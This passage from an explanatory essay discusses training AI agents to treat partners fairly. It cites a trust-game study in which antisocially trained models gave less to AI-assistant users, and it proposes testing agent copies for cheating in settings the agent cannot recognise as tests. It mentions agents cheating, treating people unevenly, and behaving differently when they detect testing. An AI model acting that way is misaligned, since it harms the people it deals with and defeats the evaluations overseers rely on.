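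Training a model directly to be fair does not require people to have any leverage over it. Some evidence suggests that training can change how evenly a model treats different partners. In *Social Priors* (2026), models played a trust game in which they could send up to $10 to another player. After the other player had reciprocated in ten exchanges, models with antisocial training sent $7.30 to an unspecified person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. Models with prosocial training sent about $8.60 to both. The game measures trust more than fairness, but the results show that training can reduce differences in treatment that a partner's record does not justify.

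Developers would still have to decide what counts as fair, and they have their own interests. El and Zou's results suggest that later training for sales or popularity could undo some of an agent's training in fairness. A sensible combination would be to train agents to be fair regardless of the other party's power, let them refuse known cheats, and use people's choices of agents as one check among several. Copying weakens reputation, but it also makes agents easier to test. Unlike a hunter with a new partner, a buyer could test an exact copy of an agent in thousands of situations where cheating seems safe before relying on it, as long as the agent cannot tell that it is being tested. The results would hold only until the developer next changed the model.
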